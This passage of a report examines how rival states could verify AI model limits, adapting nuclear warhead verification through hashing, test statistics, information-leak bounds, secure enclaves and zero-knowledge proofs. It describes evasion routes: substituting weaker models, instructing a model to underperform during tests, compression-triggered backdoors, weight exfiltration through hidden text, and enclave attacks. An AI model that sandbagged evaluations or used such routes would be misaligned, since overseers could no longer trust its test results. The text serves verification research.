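In the invented case, the attribute test is the set of 2,000 questions, and the threshold is fewer than 400 correct answers, or 20%. Both governments can publish the threshold, and the host's score stays inside the barrier. But this threshold has the same weakness as the 500-gram plutonium threshold. If a model with no real weapons knowledge would score 3%, one that scores 19% has considerable weapons knowledge and still passes. A lower threshold would make a pass more informative, and so would reveal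 more about the host's model. The questions may also miss an area of knowledge altogether, just as a list of warhead attributes may miss what makes an object a weapon.

The template test deals with substitution. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, from the institute where they did the work, notes that requiring the same model in testing and deployment could catch attempts to sneak in a weaker one. The check could go like this:

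1. When the barrier loads the model for the test, it computes a hash of the weights and of the software that runs them.
2. Later, at a time the inspector chooses, trusted equipment computes the same hash on a machine where the host is using the model.
3. The equipment compares the two hashes inside the barrier and displays only "match" or "no match".

Developers already make similar checks for their own purposes. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers in many places, each worker hashed the weights it downloaded and discarded them if the result differed from the reference. Hashing is also fast enough, since the checking tool measured in *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) processed about 310 mebibytes per second. At that rate, it would check the invented one-terabyte model in about 50 minutes.

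Rival states may not trust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines an American hash function with a Russian one, partly for political reasons, and the same approach could work for model weights.

With warheads, inspectors take the golden copy from a deployed missile and compare it with the items that the host wants to dismantle. For AI models, the golden copy is the tested file, and inspectors compare it with what the host has deployed. They still need surprise, so they should choose machines at random from those doing work that the host could not risk giving to a weaker model. If the host chose the machines, a match would show only that the tested model was running somewhere.

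### Where files differ from warheads

Comparing files is easier than comparing warheads in that there is no measurement noise, so the two sides do not have to negotiate a tolerance. Repeating a model's calculations can give slightly different results on different hardware, because the hardware rounds numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses exact hashes for recorded data but allows a tolerance for repeated calculations.

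Copying makes the inspector's job harder, because a state that deletes a model file may still have many copies, whereas giving up a warhead leaves it with one fewer. A match shows that one machine held the tested model at one moment, but it cannot rule out that another machine held a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs that a state is using far more capable models than it has submitted. They add that two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

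Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. If the host in the invented case cut each weight from eight bits to four, the file would shrink to half a terabyte and have a completely different hash. A little extra training would also change the hash, whether it corrected the model's spelling or restored its knowledge of weapons.

Comparing the two models' answers is one alternative to an exact match, but results so far are mixed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of original models from that of compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) had more success with a small model compressed to four bits. One kind of question, which allowed widely varying answers, revealed the compressed version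 in 42% of queries. Another, with a narrower range of answers, did so in only 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The equipment could also check how the host made the new file. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions research into whether compressed files can be reproduced bit for bit from the full-precision originals. If they can, the host could declare its compression method, and the barrier could apply it to the tested weights and compare the result with the deployed file. A match would prove where the file came from, but not that it behaves the same way as the tested model. *Broken on Arrival* also cites work reporting that compression can trigger malicious behaviour in a model that someone has prepared for it.

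For retuned models, the equipment could hash each part of the file separately and combine the hashes into a tree. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes this to avoid rechecking unchanged parts. An inspector could learn that the host had changed 2% of the parts, but not whether those changes mattered. The safest rule is to test the exact file the host will deploy and to test again after any change, which will be expensive if the host updates its model every few weeks.

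Models with identical weights can still behave differently. Dhekne notes that the software around a model file can change while the file stays identical byte for byte, and *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs although the weights and settings were fixed. The host could also add standing instructions for the model to answer badly during the test. The hash therefore has to cover the software, settings and instructions as well as the weights.

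### How often chance decides the result

A match between files is exact, but a score on 2,000 questions depends partly on luck. The inspector could have written a different 2,000, and the model would have known a few more or a few fewer of the answers. A model's *true rate* is the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If each question is an independent draw from that supply, the chance of passing with true rate p is the binomial sum

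P(pass) = Σ C(2000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(2000 − k), for k from 0 to 399

where C(2000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model gets right. A model with a true rate of 18% would average 360 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 17. The pass mark of 399 is more than two standard deviations higher, so the model passes about 99% of the time. A model at 22% averages 440 and passes about 1.4% of the time. At exactly 20%, the result is close to a coin toss.

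The two sides can move the pass mark away from 20% to create a margin, which shifts the errors from one side to the other:

| Model's true rate | Passes with 360 or fewer correct | Passes with 399 or fewer correct | Passes with 440 or fewer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 18% | 51% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 49% | 99% |
| 22% | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 51% |
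| 24% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.9% |

If the treaty limit is 20%, a pass mark of 360 protects the inspector because a model at the limit almost never passes. But an honest host with a model at 18% fails about half the time, and would have to bring its model down to about 16% to be reasonably sure of passing. A pass mark of 440 protects the host because a model just within the limit nearly always passes, but a model at 22% also passes half the time.

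No pass mark removes both kinds of error, but more questions reduce them. If a model passes by answering at most 1,599 of 8,000 questions correctly, one with a true accuracy of 19% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 21% about 1.4% of the time. Halving the range of accuracies where the result is in doubt takes four times as many questions, and the inspector has to write all of them and keep them secret. Related questions help less than the formula suggests, because a model that answers one correctly will probably answer the others correctly too.

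The sides could also repeat the test. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) sets out rules for doing this with warheads. Suppose a valid item passes a single test 95% of the time and an invalid one 5% of the time. If the inspectors accept an item after three passes and reject it after four failures, they will wrongly reject fewer than 1 in 1,000 valid items and wrongly accept fewer than 1 in 100 invalid ones. A valid item needs 3.2 tests on average. If an invalid item passes half the time, like a model at exactly 20%, the same assurance takes about 18 tests.

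These rules cover only random errors. A detector that always reads too high will be wrong every time, and so will a set of questions that misses the model's real expertise. The agreement also has to fix the number of attempts in advance. If a host could retry with new questions until it passed, a model at 22% would have about a 13% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Reusing the old questions would mostly reproduce the old score, while each new set uses up another 2,000 of the inspector's questions and gives the inspector another result from which to estimate the model's true rate.

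## Limiting what the answer reveals

Once the host and the inspector have agreed on a question, the host needs to know how much the answers could reveal. The upper limit depends only on how many different things the equipment can display, so it holds even if the inspector has secretly corrupted the software.

### Counting in bits

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two possibilities. Claude Shannon used the unit in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 work that founded information theory, and credited the word to J. W. Tukey. A switch with two positions stores one bit. Three such switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of positions and store three bits. In general, N switches have 2^N combinations and store N bits.

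If a light shows only "pass" or "fail" after each test, the inspector sees one of 2^k possible sequences over k tests. This limit holds even if someone has corrupted the software so that the light encodes part of the host's secrets instead of the model's score. Three tests can produce only eight sequences, so the inspector can use them to distinguish at most eight possible secrets.

The same limit applies to guessing. Suppose the inspector's best guess at a secret has probability p of being right. It can prepare one guess for each sequence it might see, which makes 2^k guesses, and none of them is more likely than p. Judged before the tests begin, its chance of ending up with the right answer is therefore at most

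2^k × p

In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) proves versions of this limit for an observer who chooses each move after seeing the previous result, and for secrets that are merely related to the data the system processes.

A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely, so most carry less. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. The answer is almost always no, so on average it reveals only about 3.5 billionths of a billionth of a bit.

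### Everything the inspector can see counts

If a display has m possible states, it can reveal at most

log2 m bits

each time. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) has a short proof of this for computer programs. A pass-or-fail light has two states, so it reveals at most 1 bit. Adding "error" as a third possible result raises the limit to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The Mayak plutonium system had a red or green result for each of its four attributes, which makes 16 combinations, or 4 bits. An error light that could come on alongside any of these would have doubled the number of states to 32, or 5 bits. MacArthur and colleagues required the system to show no results when it reports an error, so an error adds only one state, for a total of 17, or about 4.09 bits. These counts leave out the lights for the system's general condition. They also required that the equipment not show what had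 triggered an emergency shutdown, which could be an open door, a sign of tampering, a lost ground connection or an incorrectly loaded container.

Running time also counts as an output. Suppose a test can finish at any moment within a particular hour and the inspector has a watch that shows seconds. The inspector can distinguish 3,600 finishing times, each with a pass or a fail, so the test can reveal at most log2 7,200, or about 12.8 bits, of which about 11.8 come from the finishing time.

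Free text can reveal much more. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that one token can hide at most log2 of the vocabulary size in bits. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, that is 17 bits per token, so a 20-token error message could hide up to 340 bits.

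The table shows how this adds up if the inspector tests the host's model four times a year for ten years:

| What the inspector sees | Most bits per test | Most bits over 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 40 |
| Pass, fail or error | 1.58 | 63 |
| Pass or fail, and the finishing time to the second within an hour | 12.8 | 513 |
| Pass or fail, and a 20-token message | 341 | 13,640 |

Some barriers deliberately show more than a verdict. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a device that displays a neutron count in binary on a row of lights. One photograph shows a count of 11,699, which takes at least 14 lights, or 14 bits. Like Engel and Danagoulian, they rely on an undisclosed filter in the beam to protect the object's details. Displaying more bits does not necessarily leak those details, but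 the host then has to trust whatever protects the numbers.

### Verdicts, transcripts and weights

The invented model's trillion one-byte weights come to 8 trillion bits. The table compares that with what the equipment might release:

| What comes out | Most it can carry | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 verdicts | 100 bits | One 80-billionth |
| One exact score out of 2,000 | 11 bits | Less than one 700-billionth |
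| A right-or-wrong mark for each of 2,000 questions | 2,000 bits | One 4-billionth |
| 2,000 written answers of 500 tokens each | 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes | About one 470,000th |
| The weights | 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte | The whole model |

Nobody can steal the model through the verdicts. At one verdict a day, copying the weights would take about 22 billion years.

The written answers would not be enough to copy the model either, but they could carry 170,000 times as much information as the 100 verdicts. The 17 bits per token is a maximum, reached only if corrupted software could choose every token freely. Ordinary text is fairly predictable, and Rinberg and colleagues point out that a message hidden in natural-looking text can carry no more information than the text's own unpredictability allows. A host planning for the worst case should still use the maximum, and an inspector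 who needs transcripts will need another safeguard.

An ordinary commercial service releases far more data. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model whose servers send out roughly a terabyte a day, so a thief could smuggle out the weights in the outputs in about a day. In their experiments, rechecking outputs cut the capacity for hidden data to under 0.5%, which would stretch the theft to more than 200 days. They note that leaks that take months or years may not matter much, because the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

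### Small secrets

The host has secrets much smaller than its model weights, such as the 256-bit key it may use to encrypt them in storage. That key would fit into 256 verdicts, and an inspector who had already obtained the encrypted file could then read the whole model. The danger grows unevenly with the number of bits revealed. After 100 verdicts, 2^156 keys would still be possible, far too many to try, but after 200 there would be only 2^56, which code-breaking machines could already search in the late 1990s.

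A few bits can reveal details of how a model was built. If the inspector knows that the model has between 1 and 128 layers, seven bits are enough to give the exact number. One bit is enough to reveal whether the host trained the model on a particular collection of documents.

The inspector might not need to corrupt anything to learn such things. The host cannot read the 2,000 questions, so it cannot be sure that they are all about weapons. An inspector could fill the test with questions that only a model trained on certain documents would get right, and the verdict would then mostly show whether the host had trained its model on those documents. The inspector can therefore choose what the verdict reveals, although each verdict is still limited to one bit.

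Averages can hide the loss of a small secret. Mestel describes an example by Smith, an earlier researcher, in which a system reveals its entire secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. For a 256-bit key, the average leak is only 32 bits, which understates the risk of losing the whole key. Mestel, like Smith, therefore measures a leak by how much it improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret.

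### Finding an exact score with eleven verdicts

Honest software can also give away more than the two sides intended if the inspector may keep changing the threshold. Suppose the host's model got 290 of the 2,000 questions right and the equipment will say whether this score is below any number the inspector chooses. The inspector starts in the middle and halves the range each time:

1. Below 1,000? Yes, so the score is between 0 and 999.
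2. Below 500? Yes, so it is between 0 and 499.
3. Below 250? No, so it is between 250 and 499.
4. Below 375? Yes, so it is between 250 and 374.

The next seven thresholds are 312, 281, 296, 288, 292, 290 and 291, which leave 290 as the only possible score. Eleven verdicts are always enough, because eleven yes-or-no answers have 2,048 possible sequences and there are only 2,001 possible scores.

If the two sides fix eleven thresholds beforehand, the inspector learns much less. A score below 500 is also below 600, so some answers follow from others. Only 12 patterns of answers are possible, so they reveal at most about 3.6 bits. With evenly spaced thresholds, the inspector could narrow the score to a range of about 167 points, but would need all 2,000 thresholds to be sure of finding the exact score. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015)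 makes the general point that someone who chooses each question based on earlier answers can learn the same amount in fewer steps.

A fixed threshold gives the host this protection only if the software works as specified. Corrupted software could ignore the score and use eleven lights to send any eleven bits.

### How much an inspector learns from a surprise

Bit counts also leave out what the inspector already believed. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose measuring privacy by how much closer a measurement brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. The inspector starts with a probability for each set of properties the warhead might have and updates these probabilities when it sees a result. For a single warhead, the inspector learns

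log2 (P(result given the true properties) ÷ P(result as the inspector expected it))

The same formula works for an AI test. Suppose the inspector gave the host's model a 95% chance of passing, and the model's true rate is far enough from the pass mark that luck won't affect the result. If the model passes, the inspector learns log2(1 ÷ 0.95), or 0.07 bits. If it fails, the inspector learns log2(1 ÷ 0.05), or 4.3 bits. Each failing score is then 20 times as likely as the inspector had thought, so one that it had given a 1 in 1,000 chance now has a 1 in 50 chance.

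A single light can therefore reveal more than one bit without breaking the limit, because the limit applies to what the inspector can expect to learn on average before it sees the result. Here that is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.3, or about 0.29 bits. A host that already knows its model will fail can't rely on this average, because it knows the inspector will learn 4.3 bits.

The measure can also be negative. A model with a true rate of 22% has a 1.4% chance of passing by luck. If it passes, the inspector gains log2(0.014 ÷ 0.95), or about −6.1 bits, because the inspector now considers the true rate of 22% much less likely than before.

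Macdonald and Kemp regard this as an advantage over the usual approach, which measures how much less uncertain the inspector has become. An inspector who becomes certain of something false is less uncertain but has not learned the host's secret. In a simulation of 10,000 warheads with up to 100 measurements each, their measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's best estimate, compared with 0.45 for the usual one. In another simulation, they scrambled the results with random numbers unknown to the inspector, and the inspector's estimates settled on a wrong value. The usual measure still showed the inspector learning more, while theirs fell in almost all cases.

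When the inspector measures many warheads of one type, Macdonald and Kemp split its average learning into two parts. *Natural learning* comes from the real connection between the warheads' properties and the results, and the owner can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. *Corrective learning* comes from results that correct the inspector's mistaken expectations, and it has no general upper limit. For example, an inspector that had put the chance of failure at one in a million would learn about 20 bits from a failure.

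This split is less useful to the host of an AI model. Warheads of one type differ slightly, but the host submits a single file, so there is no variation to learn about. The natural part is therefore zero, and all the learning is corrective. The host can calculate the corrective part only by guessing what the inspector's intelligence services already know. Assuming the most mistaken inspector possible is not a safe substitute, because Macdonald and Kemp show that an inspector who starts further from the truth may also end up further from it. The measure is good for identifying the most revealing results, but a host that wants a limit without guessing at the inspector's beliefs has to count display states.

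Macdonald and Kemp also find that repeated measurements reveal less and less unless the results are entirely independent. Once a model has failed a test, the inspector expects it to fail the same test again, so a second failure adds almost no information. The eleven-verdict search avoids this by moving the threshold to the middle of the remaining range each time, so that pass and fail are nearly equally likely and each verdict reveals nearly one bit.

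### Rules for a testing agreement

The two governments should fix the thresholds and the number of questions before the first test. In Kowitt and colleagues' approach to warheads, treaty negotiators would likewise agree in advance on which neutron energies to measure, how long to measure them, which statistical test to apply and how large a difference counts as a mismatch. If the governments later lower the threshold for weapons knowledge, they should treat the first verdict at the new threshold as a new disclosure.

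The two sides also need to limit how often a test is repeated. *Design of a Time-Encoded Warhead Verification System* (Vujic, Krentz-Wee and colleagues, 2018) lists this among its technical challenges, since several measurements combined, or one long measurement, might reveal what a short one does not. A limit also protects the inspector. The host sees the same verdicts, and if it could submit one altered model after another, it could gradually work out which subjects the secret questions cover.

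But a strict limit conflicts with the need to test again whenever the host changes its model. Twenty updates a year for ten years would mean 200 pass-or-fail verdicts, which could reveal up to 200 bits, uncomfortably close to the size of a key. One solution is to suspend routine testing after the first failure until the two sides have dealt with it. The record could then show only 200 passes or a first failure at one of the 200 tests. Those 201 possible histories could reveal at most 7.7 bits, even if the software is corrupt.

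Mestel proves that this kind of difference is general. In a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, the information that can leak grows either in proportion to the number of steps or only with the logarithm of that number. Mestel calls the first case "dangerous" and the second "safe", and gives an efficient method for determining which applies to a given system.

Each side should keep a running total of the bits released across all inspections. MacArthur and colleagues allowed both results and container labels into an archive because neither was secret, so the two sides can work from the same record. Both sides should count every state the display could have shown, including an error light that never came on, since the inspector also learned something from its staying off. The total should also include bits released by other equipment, such as the device that reports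 whether a deployed model matches the tested one. The host can reduce the danger from accumulated bits by changing its encryption keys between inspections, so that the inspector cannot collect one key a few bits at a time.

Finally, every output needs a fixed format and a fixed time. If the two sides allow six hours for a test, the light should come on after six hours even if the model finished in four. Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson (2001), in *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System*, advise shutting equipment down immediately after an error and keeping no measurement data, but an inspector who can see when it shuts down learns something from the timing. The Mayak specification allowed the system to report an error only once the measurement was complete. The AI equipment could follow both rules by erasing its data at once and leaving the display dark until the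 six hours are up.

Engineers will still want to know what went wrong. At Mayak they could find out only after removing the secret object and switching the equipment to its open mode. For an AI test, they could try to reproduce the fault with a public model and public questions.

MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information*, warn that error-checking circuits create another path through the barrier, and designers must then protect that path too. They also argue that the inspector has a reason to prefer a minimal display, because a wrong yes-or-no answer is trivial to correct once discovered, whereas a more detailed result would be extremely hard to correct.

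## Running the test under encryption: secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Limiting the display controls what the inspector learns from a result, but the owner of the test computer can still read the weights and questions in its memory. A *secure enclave* keeps both encrypted while the test runs. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the host keeps the weights on its own machines and proves mathematically that the model's answers are genuine.

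### How an enclave identifies its software

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can report which software it runs. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with this feature. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
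2. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who reads the memory from outside should find only scrambled data.
3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware and operating system up to the program that runs the test.
4. Anyone who wants to use the enclave sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and a temporary public key for sending data to the enclave. This report is the *attestation*. The random number stops the computer's owner from passing off an old report as a new one.
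5. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. Only if they all match does the user send any data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. The developers therefore publish the source code and set up the build process so that anyone who repeats it gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Each state can then build the software itself and compute the expected hashes. The exception is the chip's lowest-level software, which users have to trust because the manufacturer keeps it closed.

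An attestation also can't reveal flaws in the software, because it proves what code was loaded, "not that the code is correct" (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). If both states approve a program with a flaw that leaks the questions, the enclave will run it and produce a valid attestation.

### Sharing an enclave with a rival

Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. With an enclave, the millionaires could agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would check the attestation and then send in their balance.

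Testing an AI model is harder because the host's inference code and the inspector's scoring code may also be secret, and neither side wants unknown code to handle its secrets.

The proposed solution is a list of permitted functions. Even secret code is built from elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. The host can therefore redact the sensitive parts of its code, and software in the enclave checks that the redacted parts call only functions on the agreed list. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it would later leave. Adding numbers is allowed, for example, but starting a network server is not. The inspector can redact parts of its scoring code in the same way.

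In the invented case, the procedure would go like this:

1. The two governments agree on the test and on who will receive the result.
2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both check the attestation.
4. If they need to, they exchange a fake model and fake questions in the right format, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
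5. The host sends in its terabyte of weights and the code that runs the model. The inspector sends in the 2,000 questions and the scoring code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with the hidden parts blacked out and checked against the list, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases "pass" or "fail" and shuts down.

The list of permitted functions keeps secrets from leaking, but it does not ensure that the answer is correct. The host wants a low score and could use ordinary arithmetic to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The inspector's hidden code could also use arithmetic to make the verdict depend on the weights instead of the score. Only the limit of one bit per verdict would then protect the host.

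### The first two trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small, old language model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, as public stand-ins for the secrets. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 AI chip in Microsoft's cloud.

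The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds went to transferring the data, running the model and returning the results. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the evaluation. The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could complete the procedure together, and they could. It did not test how well the enclave protects a valuable model, and the outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture.

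*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, designed by a team at Cambridge, that links a model's test to its later use. The enclave running the test signs a statement that ties together the hashes of the model, the test code, the questions and the result, and publishes it in a public log. When the provider later loads a model into another enclave to serve users, that enclave hashes the model and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. An inspector could use the same method to check that the host has deployed the model that passed.

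They tried it with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves had no AI chip, so the model ran slowly on ordinary processor cores, with its weights compressed to four bits each. The GPU in the last column ran the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
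| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 for the GPU comparison, but that figure matches the cost of the cores without the enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take more than six days, and the model in the invented case is 125 times larger than the one tested.

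Encryption reduced the speed by only about 10%, while the lack of a GPU reduced it a hundredfold. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for enclaves on the H100 GPU.

### The 2026 trial with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran separate evaluations. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the testers' prompts or the model's responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the arrangement to an exam whose questions the student has never seen.

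AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and other subjects. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave combined an Intel processor with a single H100 in Google's cloud.

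Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini. They also list three gaps in the protection:

- **Hidden code.** Rewriting the software that runs Gemini to use only open-source parts would have been too much work. Some proprietary code therefore went into the enclave without anyone outside inspecting it or checking it against a list of permitted functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
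- **Unrepeatable builds.** The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but building it requires private signing keys. Outsiders therefore cannot build it themselves and check that they get the same file.
- **Google's role.** Google's own services helped sign and verify the attestation, although Google also owned the model and the cloud.

A rival state would have trouble accepting any of these. Together, they would mean the inspector had to take the host's word about much of the software, which attestation is supposed to make unnecessary.

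It is also unclear how much information left the enclave. A diagram by Trask and colleagues shows the enclave sending the evaluator only aggregate scores, but they write that in the experiment AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff evaluated them. If the staff read the model's answers, the enclave was much less strict than a pass-or-fail barrier.

Google had little reason to worry about the model's answers leaving the enclave, since its customers could already get answers from the same model. A state that submits a secret model with its safeguards removed would want the answers to stay inside. Software in the enclave would then have to score them, which is easier when a question has one correct answer than when the software must judge whether a reply is harmful.

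The next obstacle is model size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the invented case would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues say their next milestone is encrypted clusters of many machines. The team behind the 2024 trial had already warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could reveal proprietary information about a model.

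In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) cites national security as one reason models or tests may have to stay confidential.

### How enclaves have failed

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that let people with physical access to a machine extract secrets from its enclaves. Both exploited how current processors encrypt memory, and a full fix would require hardware changes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported that a software-only attack had extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Someone with a chip's root secret could sign attestations for software that the chip never ran.

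AMD has introduced protections against some attacks on memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* also reports that the company has begun to narrow the range of physical attacks that work, but warns that an attacker who has the running machine and specialised equipment can still break an enclave's guarantees.

Commercial services that rely on enclaves have also faced doubts this autumn. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign to plant fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watch for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that serves models only from enclaves. The use of a planted secret shows that somebody misused a prompt, but not whether the enclave itself failed.

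*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, which helps a company worried about intruders. Between states, however, the guards work for one of the two sides. If the machine is in the host's country, the host could try to extract the inspector's questions, or the chip's signing secret, which it could use to forge a passing result. If the machine is in the inspector's country, the inspector could try to extract the model's weights. Either side could spend months on the attack, with help from a national laboratory.

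### Could rivals rely on one side's chips?

Attestation moves trust to the chip vendor, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, anyone who uses an AMD enclave has to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, wrote firmware without exploitable flaws and issues genuine certificates.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. A company renting computers from Google can reasonably assume they won't. That assumption is much riskier for China in an inspection agreement with the United States, because the American government might be able to persuade or compel an American chip maker to help. China would risk exposing its weights if it were the host, and accepting a forged pass if it were the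 inspector. The United States would face the same risks with a Chinese chip.

Trask and colleagues offer the reassurance that the closed software at the bottom is the same for every customer, so a data centre operator cannot use it to target one victim. But a government with the manufacturer's help might obtain a special batch of chips instead of the standard product.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. If the two states ran it on an American chip and a Chinese one, and both returned a pass, each side would have a result from a chip it trusted. But the weights and the questions would have to go into both chips, and breaking either enclave would be enough to leak them, so using more makers also increases the risk of a leak.

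For rival states, a commercial enclave is useful as one layer of protection, but the host should not rely on it alone to keep its weights secure. Other designs avoid the need for a shared chip by having each side bring its own machines to a sealed room.

### Proving the answers instead

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector does not have to trust anybody's chip, because it checks the result on its own computer. The systems that now exist for language models work roughly as follows:

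1. The host publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which fixes them in the way a hash does.
2. The inspector sends a question.
3. The host runs the model and records the intermediate results.
4. The host commits to these numbers too, and expresses the model's rules as equations that they must satisfy.
5. The proof software tests the equations at random points. It derives these points by hashing everything the host has committed to so far, so the host cannot choose convenient ones.
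6. The host sends the answer and the proof. To keep the weights secret, it mixes random numbers into the values that the proof reveals.

A few random points are enough because of a fact about polynomials: two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The software turns the equations into polynomials that are identical if the host computed everything correctly and different if it did not. If it picks one point at random from N possibilities, it misses an error with probability at most

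d/N

If d is one million and N is 2^124, that is about 1 in 2 × 10^31. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws points from a set of about 2^124 and calculates an error of 2^−103, or about 1 in 10^31, for the complete proof.

The equations require whole numbers, but language models normally run on rounded decimals. Solberg therefore converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text.

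This matters for an inspection because the integer version is, strictly speaking, a different model with a different hash. The host would have to deploy the integer version it had tested, or the inspector would have to accept test results from a model closely related to the deployed one. Deploying the integer version looks feasible, because Solberg's generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version when serving one user and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when serving 32.

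### What a proof costs

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

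Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other overheads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Producing it takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

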